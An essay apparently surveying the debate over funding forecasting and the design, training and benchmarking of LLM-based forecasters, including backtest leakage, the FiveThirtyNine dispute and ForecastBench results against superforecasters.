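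Critics also argue that if forecasts were valuable, companies would pay a lot for them, so a forecasting organisation that lives on grants is probably not producing much of use. One reply is that an executive who buys good forecasts gets only a small share of any rise in profits but all of the embarrassment when the forecasts show that he was wrong. Tereick adds that working out how to make judgmental forecasting profitable may cost more than any single company would recover, since others could copy the result for free. These explanations make the lack of customers weaker evidence that forecasts are worthless. But the first is still bad news for funders, because an executive who won't buy a forecast for fear of embarrassment may not act on a free one.

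### Forecasting as a game

Abramovitch attributes the continued funding to culture. Forecasting is fun, and it rewards people for being right when others are wrong. It also feels like a contribution to public knowledge, even when someone has only moved the price on a question about AI from 57% to 53%. He also likes board games, but doesn't claim that playing them improves the world. He estimates that the community has spent thousands of person-years on forecasting.

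People may overrate forecasting because they enjoy it, but that is not evidence that forecasting is useless, since useful work can also be enjoyable. Habryka doubts this explanation because effective altruists were interested in forecasting long before anyone built platforms with leaderboards. A stronger objection is that the platforms may take time from better activities. Lifland wrote that he had been "somewhat addicted" to two of them, and was not sure that using such sites was more valuable than what their users would otherwise have done.

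An earlier essay, *Is AI forecasting a waste of effort on the margin?*, made a similar argument about serious research. A charitable fund had offered up to $1.5 million for work that changed its estimates of when advanced AI would arrive and how likely it was to end in disaster. The essay warned that the prize could attract people who would otherwise have tried to make AI safe. A researcher could predict everything about advanced AI correctly without making it any safer.

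The essay borrows a rule from computing, Amdahl's law, which limits how much one can speed up a whole process by speeding up one part of it. If a part takes up a fraction f of the total time and becomes s times faster, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

Suppose choosing what to work on takes a tenth of the effort in AI safety and the work itself takes the rest. Even if forecasting made that choice effortless, the whole process would be only about 1.11 times as fast.

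The rule assumes that the other nine tenths are worth doing. A forecast that a line of research will fail can save all the effort that would have gone into that research, so it may be worth much more than the time spent producing it. One reader applied this point to the prize itself, arguing that a fund that became convinced of the danger might move most of its money to AI. The author agreed that such particulars would usually outweigh the general arguments, and soon considered those arguments less important. The narrower claim that survives is that further forecasting is wasted once people are so confident about what to do that no likely forecast would change their minds.

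### Forecasters who may be confidently wrong

Unlike the critics so far, who fear that forecasts change nothing, a reader who responded to the Forecasting Research Institute fears that they do harm. The institute says it has informed AI companies' scaling policies, which set out the safeguards a company will adopt as its systems become more capable. The reader pointed out that superforecasters in the institute's tournament on existential risk thought AI was very unlikely to cause human extinction. If the superforecasters are badly wrong, a company that consults them may adopt weaker safeguards than it would have chosen without them.

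Josh Rosenberg, the institute's chief executive, replied that its work with companies had mostly concerned AI's use in biological and cyber attacks, risks on which superforecasters and specialists had largely agreed. This limits the damage that mistaken views about extinction could have done. But both groups could be wrong in the same direction, so their agreement does not show that the advice was good. Rosenberg himself says that both have often underestimated how fast AI is improving.

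The objection also assumes the reader already knows that the true risk is high. Someone who thinks the superforecasters are right would expect their advice to prevent wasted precautions. Without an independent way to check forecasts of extinction, each side will judge the advisers by whether they share its view. The objection also conflicts with Abramovitch's main complaint, because forecasts that nobody acts on cannot have made policy worse.

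### The Forecasting Research Institute's reply

Rosenberg gave the most detailed defence of the field, in a long comment on Abramovitch's post. He began by declaring a conflict of interest, because he runs the institute, which he founded with Philip Tetlock and others, and it depends on the kind of grant that Abramovitch wants to end. Abramovitch told Rosenberg to assume that he would overrate forecasting's usefulness. Several of the other detailed defences also came from people who work in forecasting, though they are the most likely to know of successes that are not public.

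He objects to the comparison with malaria nets and cage-free hens because he sees the institute's research as more like the work of a think tank, or of a measurement body such as Our World in Data, which publishes statistics for anyone to use. Such work helps many people a little, so its effects are hard to trace. Since governments and charities spend billions of dollars on AI policy, he thinks it is reasonable to spend a very small fraction of that on finding out whose views about AI to trust.

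That is a fairer comparison, but it doesn't show that forecasting passes the test. Rosenberg admits that most evaluations of think tanks have disappointed him, so nobody knows how much good the comparison group does. Abramovitch replied that impact can be hard to measure without being impossible to measure. He would like the institute to estimate how much a changed decision was worth and how much its work raised the probability of that change. For example, if the better choice was worth $200 million more than the alternative, and advice made it five percentage points more likely, the advice was worth $10 million.

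Another reader noticed that nearly all of Rosenberg's arguments concerned AI, and concluded that the institute should compete with other AI safety work for money. Rosenberg broadly agreed. That comparison is a harder test, because Lifland had judged most of Open Philanthropy's forecasting grants to be worth much less than its AI safety grants.

Rosenberg also argues that much of the institute's influence is confidential, including work with AI companies and national security officials. The institute shows the details mainly to its funders. The lack of public evidence still counts against forecasting, but how strongly depends on how likely a success was to become public. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose someone initially thinks there is a 50% chance that forecasting grants have improved important decisions. If a success would have become public nine times in ten, finding none should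 lower her estimate to about 9%. If it would have become public only three times in ten, her estimate should fall only to about 41%. Even a full account of the confidential work might show only that officials listened, not that they made better decisions.

Rosenberg concedes that forecasting's impact has been far from what he had long dreamed of. He says the field still struggles to identify people who are accurate about AI and to match its conditional forecasts to what decision-makers need. Numerical forecasts are most useful alongside detailed research that explains them, but that research often does not exist. He is still unsure whether forecasting will have enough impact in future.

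### Better distribution or no demand

Several readers of Abramovitch's post took a position between his and Rosenberg's. They agreed that the results had been poor but blamed how the money had been spent. The Swift Centre thought funders had spent too much on platforms and research, and almost nothing on helping particular decision-makers use forecasts. Another reader compared forecasting to seat belts and childproof medicine caps, which worked well but became common only after people campaigned for them. On this view, funders should now pay to get forecasts to officials in a form they can use.

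The same reader argued that past waste is irrelevant to the next grant. Suppose the first $100 million produced only $10 million of benefit, but another $10 million would raise the total to $30 million. The programme as a whole would still be a failure, but the new grant would return twice its cost. Abramovitch answered that investors should avoid a start-up that says its unpopular product only needs better marketing. He said that useful products spread quickly, as chatbots did, and that nearly everyone important has already heard of prediction markets.

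The reasoning about the next grant is sound, but people could use it to defend any failed programme, so it needs evidence that the new spending would work better than the old. Abramovitch's reply also has a weakness, because an official may know all about prediction markets and still find none that covers the decision she has to make.

The superforecaster at Founders Pledge argued that there is little point in paying for slightly more precise forecasts, because no important institution would respond differently to 63% than to 65%. (The difference between 0.1% and 1% does matter when guarding against catastrophe.) The money would be better spent on getting institutions to forecast routinely, because producing a forecast makes staff define their questions and discuss their disagreements openly. This process matters more than the resulting number. If so, accuracy scores will not capture much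 of the benefit, and an AI system that supplies only the number will not provide it.

Abramovitch suggested that asking three smart people would be more useful than consulting a crowd. Eva Vivalt, who works on a platform that collects forecasts of social science experiments, replied that this is also forecasting, and that research shows how to do it better. In her team's work, averaging several people's forecasts cut the mean squared error by about 60%, and further adjustments cut the remaining error by about 60%. Researchers can use such forecasts to decide how many participants an experiment needs. But Vivalt says that five forecasts bring much of the benefit of a crowd, which weakens the case for platforms with thousands of users.

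### Whether automation changes the argument

Almost all of this record is about human forecasters. Rosenberg expects that AI may soon make good forecasts more than 100 times cheaper and faster. An analyst could then ask the question she cares about, supply confidential documents and get a full explanation. Researchers could test the AI on far more questions than any person would answer. They could also ask it for thousands of conditional forecasts to find out which disagreements matter most, which people would find tedious.

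Abramovitch replies that people in almost every field can claim that AI will transform it. He adds that if AI systems are going to produce excellent forecasts anyway, charities can wait for them. One answer is Finnveden's argument that even a short delay could matter.

The past failures of human forecasting are good evidence about whether people will use forecasts, but much weaker evidence about what an automated forecaster can do. One Metaculus user said he seldom learned much from the questions he posted because too few people answered them, and an AI system could fix that. It wouldn't fix other problems, such as executives' fear of embarrassment. Lifland had a low opinion of the forecasting platforms, but in 2024 he ranked AI tools for forecasting and reasoning first among forecasting grants worth making. He still worried that even good tools would fail to persuade people whose beliefs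 depend on status and social circles.

### The points in dispute

The two sides disagree, or lack the evidence to agree, on six points:

1. Whether researchers can build automated forecasters and measure their skill reliably on events that have already happened, without waiting years for answers.
2. Whether these systems are now as accurate as the best human forecasters. Rosenberg's hope of cheap, good forecasts depends on it.
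3. Whether skill on ordinary questions extends to catastrophic risks, where a confident mistake could do the most harm.
4. Whether people judge better after taking advice from an AI system.
5. Whether institutions act on forecasts, and whether their decisions improve when they do.
6. Whether grants for these tools favour safety, given what else the money could buy, what companies will build anyway and who else would benefit from better prediction.

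## How automated forecasters are built, trained and tested on past events

Most automated forecasters run on the same language models as ordinary chatbots. They differ mainly in their scaffold, the program around the model that lets it search for information, splits up the question, runs the model several times and combines the answers. Some developers also train the model itself on events that have already happened. Testing a forecaster can be harder than building one, because questions about the future may take years to resolve and tests on old questions often expose the forecaster to the answers.

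### One question, step by step

Suppose a shipping company wants to know whether dockworkers at its main port will strike before the end of the year. (The dispute and its numbers are invented.) Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds describe the stages such a question goes through in a system from the company Cassi. They wrote their article, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, for the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench.

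The system first writes sub-questions and search queries. For a question about a dockworkers' strike, it might ask when the current contract runs out, whether the union has held a strike vote and whether the government can order the workers back. It then searches the web and filters the results for relevance and recency. An article about dockworkers on another continent is of little use, as is a March report that talks are going well if they collapsed in September.

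Filtering by date can exclude old articles, which often contain the base rate, or how often similar events happened in the past. If the union went on strike in six of its last ten contract years, 60% is a sensible starting point, but this week's news may not include that history. At least one sub-question should therefore be about earlier disputes.

Next, several models make forecasts from the collected material and give their reasons. The version of Cassi that Bastani and colleagues describe used OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. Another language model then analyses the reasoning and produces the final forecast.

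If the question comes from a prediction platform, the system also compares its forecast with the market price. When the two are far apart, a language model reviews the forecast and may revise it. This step improved Cassi's Brier score by nearly 0.01, at a time when only 0.017 separated the best AI systems from superforecasters. The improvement came from the traders' judgement, not the system's own research. The shipping company could not rely on this step, because there is probably no prediction market for questions about its port.

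Cassi has since refined how the system gathers and organises information, but the overall design was much the same in the summer of 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The company xAI tied with Cassi using a simpler design. It gave its model Grok the question, two kinds of search and a tool for running calculations, then averaged eight forecasts.

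Such research is quick and fairly cheap. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes paying the company FutureSearch $8 for a forecast that took five minutes and cited 212 sources.

### Combining and recalibrating forecasts

Suppose five runs of a system put the chance of a strike at 60%, 65%, 70%, 70% and 80%. Cassi leaves the combining to a language model, but many developers use a formula. A common choice is to average the log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability p are

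ln(p / (1 − p)).

The five forecasts become 0.41, 0.62, 0.85, 0.85 and 1.39. Their average is 0.82, which converts back to 69%.

The plain average is also 69%, so averaging the log-odds makes no difference here. The choice of method matters more when some forecasts are close to 0 or 1. The plain average of 1% and 50% is about 26%, while averaging the log-odds gives 9%, because moving from 50% to 1% takes much stronger evidence than moving from 50% to 26%. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), Kevin Murphy compared the two methods on 400 past questions from ForecastBench. Averaging more runs improved accuracy, and using log-odds improved it a little further.

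Some developers then move the result further from 50%. Multiplying the average log-odds of 0.82 by 1.5 gives 1.23, or 77%. This makes sense if each run found different evidence. For example, two analysts both start at 50%. One learns that the union has voted to strike, the other that the employer has broken off talks, and each moves to 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, someone who knew both would multiply the odds, giving 49 to 9, or 84%. Averaging the analysts' forecasts still gives 70%, which is too cautious.

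If both analysts had read the same article, 70% would be right, and moving it further from 50% would make the forecast overconfident. Five runs of one model with one search engine are often closer to this case, because they tend to find the same pages and interpret them the same way. If the true chance of a strike was 69%, moving the forecast from 69% to 77% raises the expected Brier score by about 0.006.

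Developers can use resolved questions to estimate how much to stretch forecasts. The usual method, Platt scaling, fits one number that multiplies the log-odds and another that shifts them up or down. Whether it helps depends on the model. Murphy found small gains for Kimi K2.5 but no clear gain for Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) found that Platt scaling made the Brier score of a forecaster built on GPT-5.1 about 1.7% worse. Cassi does not recalibrate, because it finds that current models are already well calibrated. Recalibration corrects a particular model's systematic errors, so developers who switch models have to check again whether it helps.

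Another adjustment is to limit extreme forecasts. Murphy's system never submits a probability below 2% or above 98%. This prevents a heavy penalty when a run misreads the question and produces a forecast of 0% or 100%, but it would also raise a correct estimate of 0.1% to 2%, which is twenty times too high.

### Early attempts

The 2021 agenda suggested testing forecasting systems on historical events. In 2022, Zou and colleagues, including two of the agenda's supporters, Hendrycks and Mazeika, built such a test, called Autocast. It combined questions from forecasting tournaments with a dated news archive, so that a model could read only articles published before the forecast. The language models of the time did far worse than human forecasters.

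More powerful models did not immediately solve the problem. In 2023, Schoenegger and Park entered GPT-4 in a live tournament on Metaculus, where it did no better than answering 50% to every question.

Halawi and colleagues built a system close to the modern scaffold in 2024. A language model wrote search queries, rated the articles that came back and summarised the most relevant ones before making forecasts. They also trained a model on examples of its own reasoning that had led to better forecasts than the crowd's. Their system had an average Brier score of 0.179, compared with 0.149 for the crowd. FutureSearch's *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting* judged their paper by far the best of four prominent ones from that year, but objected that it gave the impression AI had nearly caught up. Halawi and colleagues had described a difference of 0.02 as large. FutureSearch declared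 an interest, since simple systems that forecast superbly would make much of its work obsolete.

### Training on outcomes

A scaffold does not change the model inside it. To improve the model, developers use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many questions and training strengthens whatever reasoning led to high scores. Developers can score each attempt using only the event's outcome, so they do not have to write out ideal reasoning for the model to copy.

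The difficulty is finding enough good questions. Forecasting sites have relatively few, and most of those are yes-or-no questions. A model can reason badly and still answer about half of these correctly, so training will often reward bad reasoning.

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, used a language model to turn news articles into forecasting questions, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025. They requested three questions about each of 248,321 articles. Another model rejected questions that the article did not clearly answer, chose the best one from each article and rewrote any wording that gave the answer away. This left 52,183 of the roughly 745,000 questions. Training on questions with the giveaways left in made a model worse at forecasting, possibly because it learned to look for hints.

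The model had to give an answer and the probability q that the answer was right. Part of its reward was an adapted Brier score, equal to 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is p, the expected reward is

p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q².

The expected reward is highest when q equals p, so the model does best by reporting its true confidence. But even then, the expected reward is only p². If the model's best guess has a 10% chance of being right, that is 0.01, so the model gains little from trying unusual answers to hard questions. Chandak and colleagues therefore added a separate reward for correct answers, though rewarding correctness alone harmed calibration.

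The trained model had 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, which is small by current standards. It matched much larger commercial models on questions from May to August 2025. The researchers trained it only on events up to April, took the test questions from different news outlets, and let it read only articles published at least a month before each question resolved. These are good precautions, but the result doesn't show how the model compares with people. Questions written from the news also tend to be about things that happened rather than things that didn't.

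Training on past events also teaches a model what happened, which can let it answer other training questions without using judgement. For example, a model that has learned who won an election can work out the answer to a question about the winning party's primary. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that putting the questions in date order removes this shortcut but still doesn't give the model proper practice at forecasting further ahead.

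### Updating beliefs and settling disagreements

A model can lose track of important information as text accumulates during a long search. To prevent this, Murphy's system writes a short summary at each step, giving a probability, a level of confidence, the main evidence on each side and the questions still open. The system then decides whether to search further or submit its forecast, with a limit of ten steps. In the strike example, it might start at 50%, move to 65% after finding news of the ballot, and note that it still needs to check whether a court could block the strike, which it would search for next.

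This resembles Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, but the model writes down a new probability without calculating it. Murphy also tried having the model estimate how strongly each piece of evidence favoured one outcome, then used a formula to update the probability. Those forecasts were less accurate.

He measured the effect of the summaries with the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score). A perfect forecaster scores 100, and someone who always says 50% scores 50.

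| Model | Score without summaries | Change with summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.2 | +3.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.3 | +2.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.2 | −0.4 |

The small drop for GPT-5.4 could be chance. The summaries helped only the Gemini models, so a scaffold that improves one model may not help another. Murphy does not know why only Gemini benefited, though he noticed that the summaries made separate Gemini runs agree more closely on questions from prediction markets.

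He also compared his system with a baseline that used no language model. The baseline repeated the market price where there was one and otherwise gave the historical frequency. The system beat the baseline by 3.4 points overall, but most of the lead came from questions about statistical series, such as whether a share price would rise. On market questions it was 2.3 points ahead, a difference that could be due to chance. Since the system's input included the market prices, a good score on those questions is weak evidence that it can forecast without them.

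The *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report from the investment firm Bridgewater, describes a different way to combine forecasts from several runs, in which another language model, the supervisor, reconciles them. If one run puts the chance of a strike at 90% and another at 40%, one of them may have mistaken a threat for a formal announcement, and averaging would hide the error. Each run chooses its own searches of high-quality news sources as it goes, and a final statistical recalibration offsets the models' biases.

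In a backtest on two past rounds of ForecastBench, the AIA Forecaster scored 0.108 and the superforecasters 0.111, which is effectively a tie. It did worse than the market price on a harder set of questions from busy prediction markets. But combining its forecasts with the price was more accurate than using the price alone, which suggests its forecasts contained information the traders had missed. It isn't clear how much the supervisor contributes. When Murphy tried a version of the supervisor in preliminary experiments, it did worse than a simple average.

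### Probabilities that contradict each other

Suppose a system gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning an election by at least one percentage point and a 45% chance of winning by at least five. Anyone who wins by five points has also won by one, so at least one of these forecasts must be wrong. Such contradictions are common because systems usually research each question separately. They are a problem for someone who has to act on both forecasts.

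Yuan and colleagues use the reasoning behind forecasts to resolve contradictions between them. For each question, a language model writes related ones: the opposite event, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen, and a chain of increasingly broad events. The forecaster answers them all, and a small, specially trained model then reads the answers and reasons together and revises the probabilities. Moving both the 40% and 45% forecasts to 42.5% would remove the contradiction without identifying its cause. If the 45% forecast relied on a new poll that the 40% forecast had missed, it might be better to raise the 40%.

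The researchers tested this on questions that ForecastBench released between May and July 2026. The Brier score improved by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138, and measures of inconsistency fell by 82% to 90%. Part of the accuracy gain may come from asking more questions, since averaging ten runs on the original question improved the score by 6.6%, but averaging left about half of the inconsistency. When the researchers hid the reasoning from the small model, the accuracy gain shrank to 2.7%.

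Forecasts can be checked for consistency before the outcome is known, so a contradiction between two forecasts for 2050 can be found now. But consistent forecasts can still be inaccurate. A system that gives every event 50% and its opposite 50% is consistent on those pairs, but its forecasts don't distinguish likely events from unlikely ones.

### How backtests mislead

The cleanest test of a forecaster is to ask it about future events and wait for the outcomes. This is slow, and *Evaluating strategic reasoning in forecasting agents*, a study of forecasting on past questions, notes that the news keeps changing, so a developer cannot test an improved system on the same question under the same conditions. Backtests avoid both problems by using questions whose outcomes are already known. They are fair only if the system sees nothing from after the forecast date, and Paleka and colleagues found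 several ways this fails.

Search engines are one source of leakage, because publishers often update a page without changing its date. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the winner of the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, and limited the results to January through September of that year. One page was dated January but mentioned the prize, which the committee did not announce until October.

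The ranking of search results can reveal information about later events, even when the pages themselves are unaltered. A search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 prominently returned pages about the city's virology institute, which became internationally famous only after the pandemic began, because the search engine had ranked old pages using newer knowledge. Removing pages that mention later events does not solve this, since the ranking can reveal those events through pages that don't mention them.

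A model's training data can also reveal the outcomes of test questions. Developers publish a cut-off date for this data mainly to warn users that later information may be missing, and they don't guarantee that all of it is. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cut-off of October 2023 at first responded that it had no information about any meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that year. When researchers told it that its cut-off was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. This may have been a guess, because newspapers were already discussing a visit in October. A model's release date is a safer limit, but it leaves fewer past events to test on.

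Choosing questions with hindsight can also give away their answers. In 2021 someone could have asked whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so if the question appears in a backtest in 2025, the answer must be no, because otherwise the question would still be open. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions used by Halawi's team had resolved early in this way. If a system scores 0.18 on ordinary questions and 0 on these, its average improves by about 0.007, which is nearly half of what AI forecasters gained on ForecastBench in the year to October 2025. Researchers can avoid this problem by using only questions that were certain to resolve by the test date, whatever the answer.

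Questions written from news reports after the event are often worse. One dataset asked whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a street in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask that beforehand, so such a specific question suggests that the answer is yes. Even weak classifiers could answer more than 80% of that dataset's yes-or-no questions correctly.

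A system can also match human forecasters by copying them. People on the site Manifold began betting in May 2023 on whether AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. If a model's training data or search results included their probabilities, comparing the model with the crowd would be circular.

Finally, ranking forecasters by score can reward gambling. Suppose forty questions all depend on one election that is a coin toss, so that together they provide about as much evidence as a single question. A forecaster who says 50% to each scores 0.25. One who answers as if a particular candidate were certain to win scores 0 half the time and 1 otherwise, an average of 0.5. The second forecaster is much worse but has an even chance of coming top in any one contest.

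### The FiveThirtyNine dispute

In September 2024 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit headed by Dan Hendrycks, released a free forecasting bot called FiveThirtyNine. In *Superhuman Automated Forecasting*, Phan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) said it was better than experienced human forecasters and about as good as crowds of them. They argued that this made the bot superhuman, since crowds usually beat individuals. They hoped it would help policymakers make less biased decisions.

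The bot used a simple procedure in which GPT-4o wrote search queries, summarised the articles they returned, and listed and weighed reasons for and against the event. It then adjusted for the news media's preference for bad and sensational stories, gave a tentative probability and reconsidered it. Phan and colleagues tested the bot on 177 past Metaculus questions, restricting its searches to articles published before a set date. Its accuracy was 87.7%, with a margin of error of 1.4 points, compared with 87.0% for the crowd. The 0.7-point gap would be consistent with a tie even if the test had been perfect. Accuracy is also not a proper score, so it does not reliably reward honest probabilities.

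Critics soon found signs of leakage. Phan and colleagues had used the example question of whether Israel would attack Iran before May 2024. One critic, commenting on *AI forecasting bots incoming*, a copy of the announcement on the forum LessWrong, described searching Google for such an attack and excluding pages from after 1 October 2023. The first result was dated August 2022 but included updates from April 2024.

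Danny Halawi, whose own system had come closest to the crowd in careful tests that year, then ran the bot's code on 324 questions that opened after November 2023. It scored 0.195 and the crowd 0.141. He also found that GPT-4o could name the person who became speaker of the US House of Representatives at the end of October 2023, though the developers had assumed a knowledge cutoff earlier that month. The original test material included a question about who would become speaker.

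FutureSearch separately objected that the bot beat the crowd only after the developers had recalibrated the bot's forecasts but not the crowd's. The bot's raw Brier score was 0.100, slightly worse than the crowd's 0.095. Recalibration improved the bot's score to 0.093.

Users also found odd answers. One asked for the chance that Iran would possess a nuclear weapon before 2030, 2040 and 2050, and got 35%, 30% and 30%. The chance should not fall for later dates, because a country that has a weapon before 2030 has also had one before 2040, even if it later gives it up, as another reader suggested Iran might. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 9/16/24* (2024) describes asking about Próspera, a small experimental city in Honduras. The bot gave a 35% chance that the city would have at least 1,000 residents in 2027, and the same chance that it would have 100,000 a year later. The bot had found plenty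 of news articles but had not worked out the current population or growth rate.

A reader commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *AI forecasting bots incoming* wondered whether the bot's search for articles affected its forecasts. The bot and ordinary ChatGPT both gave an 85% chance that China would land on the Moon before 2050, although ChatGPT had received none of the articles. A few examples can't show whether the search makes a difference, especially when they concern distant events on which recent news has little bearing.

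The developers replied that they had screened out leaked articles more carefully than the critics assumed. The critic who had found the updated page looked at the code and partly agreed, because the code did check for labels showing when a publisher had last changed an article, but still doubted that those labels were reliable. Paleka and colleagues explain that screening can also distort a test in the bot's favour. An article may have pointed to the wrong outcome before its publisher updated it. Human forecasters could have read and believed the original, but the bot never sees it because the article has been screened out.

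Phan and colleagues also defended the word "superhuman", comparing the bot to image classifiers that beat people on a standard test but fail on unusual pictures. They acknowledged that it did badly on very recent events, sometimes contradicted itself and could lead people to neglect unlikely disasters. The versions of the announcement on the two forums described the bot more cautiously.

Halawi's test was informal, and one reader reasonably wanted someone else to repeat it. But the test used the developers' own code on newer questions, and the bot scored about halfway between the crowd and someone who always says 50%. This result is much stronger evidence against the claim than a 0.7-point lead in a test that leaked information about the answers was for it. Metaculus offered to cover the running costs if the developers entered the bot in a live contest, where it could not have seen the answers.

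### Restricting what the system can see

Newer backtests guard against leakage more carefully. Murphy used models with cut-offs before the test dates and added four safeguards. His search tool filtered pages by date, a language model checked the results for later information, data tools stopped at the forecast date, and the system could not open pages that would reveal the answer. A second model still found later information in 1.5% of the remaining results. If a forecaster reads forty results and the leaks are spread evenly, there is about a 45% chance that at least one contains later information. Much of that information will be unrelated to the answer, so the effect on the score could be small.

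A stricter approach is to cut the forecaster off from the live web. Bench to the Future, a test by FutureSearch, saves web pages while each question is still open and later lets forecasters search only those copies, which nobody can edit. However, a forecaster can't follow a lead that the saved pages don't cover, and researchers need a new set of pages once models have trained on the outcomes. The order of the search results can also leak information about the outcome, because it comes from a live search engine.

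In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) tested agents on 287 questions set as of 1 July 2026, using both an archive and the live web. The archive holds about 20 million news pages from before that date, and their own search tool ranks these pages using only the archive's contents. For pages from the live web, a language model that is not given the question or the answer judges whether the text was public before 1 July, and withholds the page if this is unclear.

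Withholding the answers from the reviewer prevents it from removing legitimate predictions just because they came true. In another test, called Agentic Time Machine, the filter had the answers. It removed a prediction of an award nomination because the prediction had turned out to be right, even though it was published two days before the announcement and a forecaster at the time could have read it.

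The reviewer withheld 16% of the web pages it checked. When Wang and colleagues had it examine about 3,000 pages again with more effort, it found later information that it had first let through in only 0.5% of them. Search improved the forecasts of all eight models they tested, whether the models used the archive, the screened web or both. The improvement from the archive alone is reassuring, because its pages cannot contain later events. The best systems roughly matched market prices on the 54 questions that had them, a small sample. On about a quarter of all the questions, the models did worse on average than always forecasting 50%. Hindsight could still affect the test, because people or models that could see the outcomes wrote some of the questions.

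A backtest with inflated scores can still help improve a system, because a developer choosing between two versions mainly needs to know which is better. FutureSearch reports in *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) that it did most of its development on resolved questions, and that the resulting bot then ranked first of 163 in a live Metaculus tournament. But leakage can also distort the comparison between versions, because a version that reads more pages has more chances to find a leaked answer. Reading more can also improve forecasts without leakage. In Wang and colleagues' screened test, the models that read the most pages generally gained the most from search. A leaky backtest would combine both effects, and the developer could not tell how much of the higher score would carry over to questions about the future.

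## Whether AI systems now match the best human forecasters

Live tests avoid the leaks that spoil backtests, because nobody knows the answers when the forecasts are made. Two organisations run most of the live comparisons with top human forecasters. On ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, several AI systems roughly matched superforecasters in July 2026. In contests on Metaculus, a team of professional forecasters has beaten a team of the best bots every time, though the margins in 2026 were small enough to be due to chance.

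### How ForecastBench compares people and machines

ForecastBench tests AI systems on 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks. Half are dataset questions, which a program writes from regularly updated records such as share prices, inflation figures and riot counts. For example, one from September 2025 was whether riots in the Philippines over a 30-day period would exceed their average for the past year. The other half are market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, such as whether fighting between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 military casualties by the end of September 2025. The two halves count equally.

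AI systems have an advantage on dataset questions, since much of the work is looking up a series and calculating how often it rises. The Forecasting Research Institute considers market questions a better test of human-like skill because they often require judgement about one-off events. But some don't, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, which can largely be answered with climate data.

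ForecastBench's human scores come from a single exercise on 21 July 2024, in which 39 superforecasters answered a set of questions. The benchmark uses the median of their forecasts. Karger, Bastani and colleagues found the superforecasters more accurate than the best language model of the time, with a p-value below 0.001. This means that if the two had been equally accurate, a gap this large would have arisen by chance in fewer than one in a thousand tests.

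The institute has published no superforecaster scores since, and newer AI systems have answered entirely different questions. ForecastBench therefore adjusts each Brier score for the difficulty of the question. For a market question, difficulty is the squared error of the market price on the day the forecasts were due. If the market price implied a 60% chance of an event that then happened, the squared error was 0.16. A forecaster who said 70% had a squared error of 0.09 and gets credit for the difference.

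Dataset questions have no market price, so a statistical model (a two-way fixed effects model) estimates each forecaster's skill and each question's difficulty together. It relies on systems that answered both old and new questions. Suppose superforecasters beat AI model A by 0.03 on questions from 2024, and a newer AI model B beats A by 0.02 on questions from 2025. The estimate then puts B 0.01 behind the superforecasters, although B and the superforecasters never answered the same question. This works only if A forecast equally well in both years, but A's knowledge was a year older by 2025. The institute limits this problem by excluding AI models once they are more than a year past their training cut-off, but more models are then needed to link the 2024 results to the present.

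### From a clear gap to no clear gap

*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported that superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best AI system, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. Lower scores are better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25, so the superforecasters' error was 68% below that baseline and GPT-4.5's was 60% below it. The public's median forecast ranked 22nd, after ranking second only to the superforecasters a year earlier. AI scores were improving by about 0.016 a year, which suggested that AI would match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a plausible range from December 2025 to January 2028.

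GPT-4.5 owed much of its score to the recent market prices that the main leaderboard provides with market questions. It mostly repeated those prices. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with them, and on 26 of 122 questions it submitted the exact price.

By January 2026 the gap was 0.017. In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* still reported a clear human lead on market questions, 80.3 to 75.8 on the Brier Index (higher is better). AI systems caught up on dataset questions in May. In July the institute announced that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall. The p-values were 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two xAI entries, and 0.14 for a Google DeepMind entry. Cassi's system had also moved ahead of the superforecasters on market questions.

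A p-value of 0.41 means that if Cassi and the superforecasters were equally accurate, luck would produce a gap at least this large, in the same direction, about 41% of the time. This gives no reason to think they differ, but it doesn't prove they are equal, because a test with too little data can also produce a high p-value when there is a real difference. For example, if superforecasters were better by 0.01 and the comparison had a standard error of 0.015, the usual one-sided test would miss the difference about five times in six.

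To show that two forecasters are about equally accurate, researchers would have to decide in advance how large a difference they will ignore, then collect enough questions to rule out a larger one. The institute does not claim to have done this. It warned in its announcement that the margins of error overlap substantially, that further outcomes could change the ranking, and that the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

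### The 2024 baseline

Good Judgment sells forecasts by professional superforecasters to governments, companies and charities, so it stands to lose customers if people believe software is just as good. The institute also has an interest, because it depends on grants and dramatic results draw attention to its benchmark.

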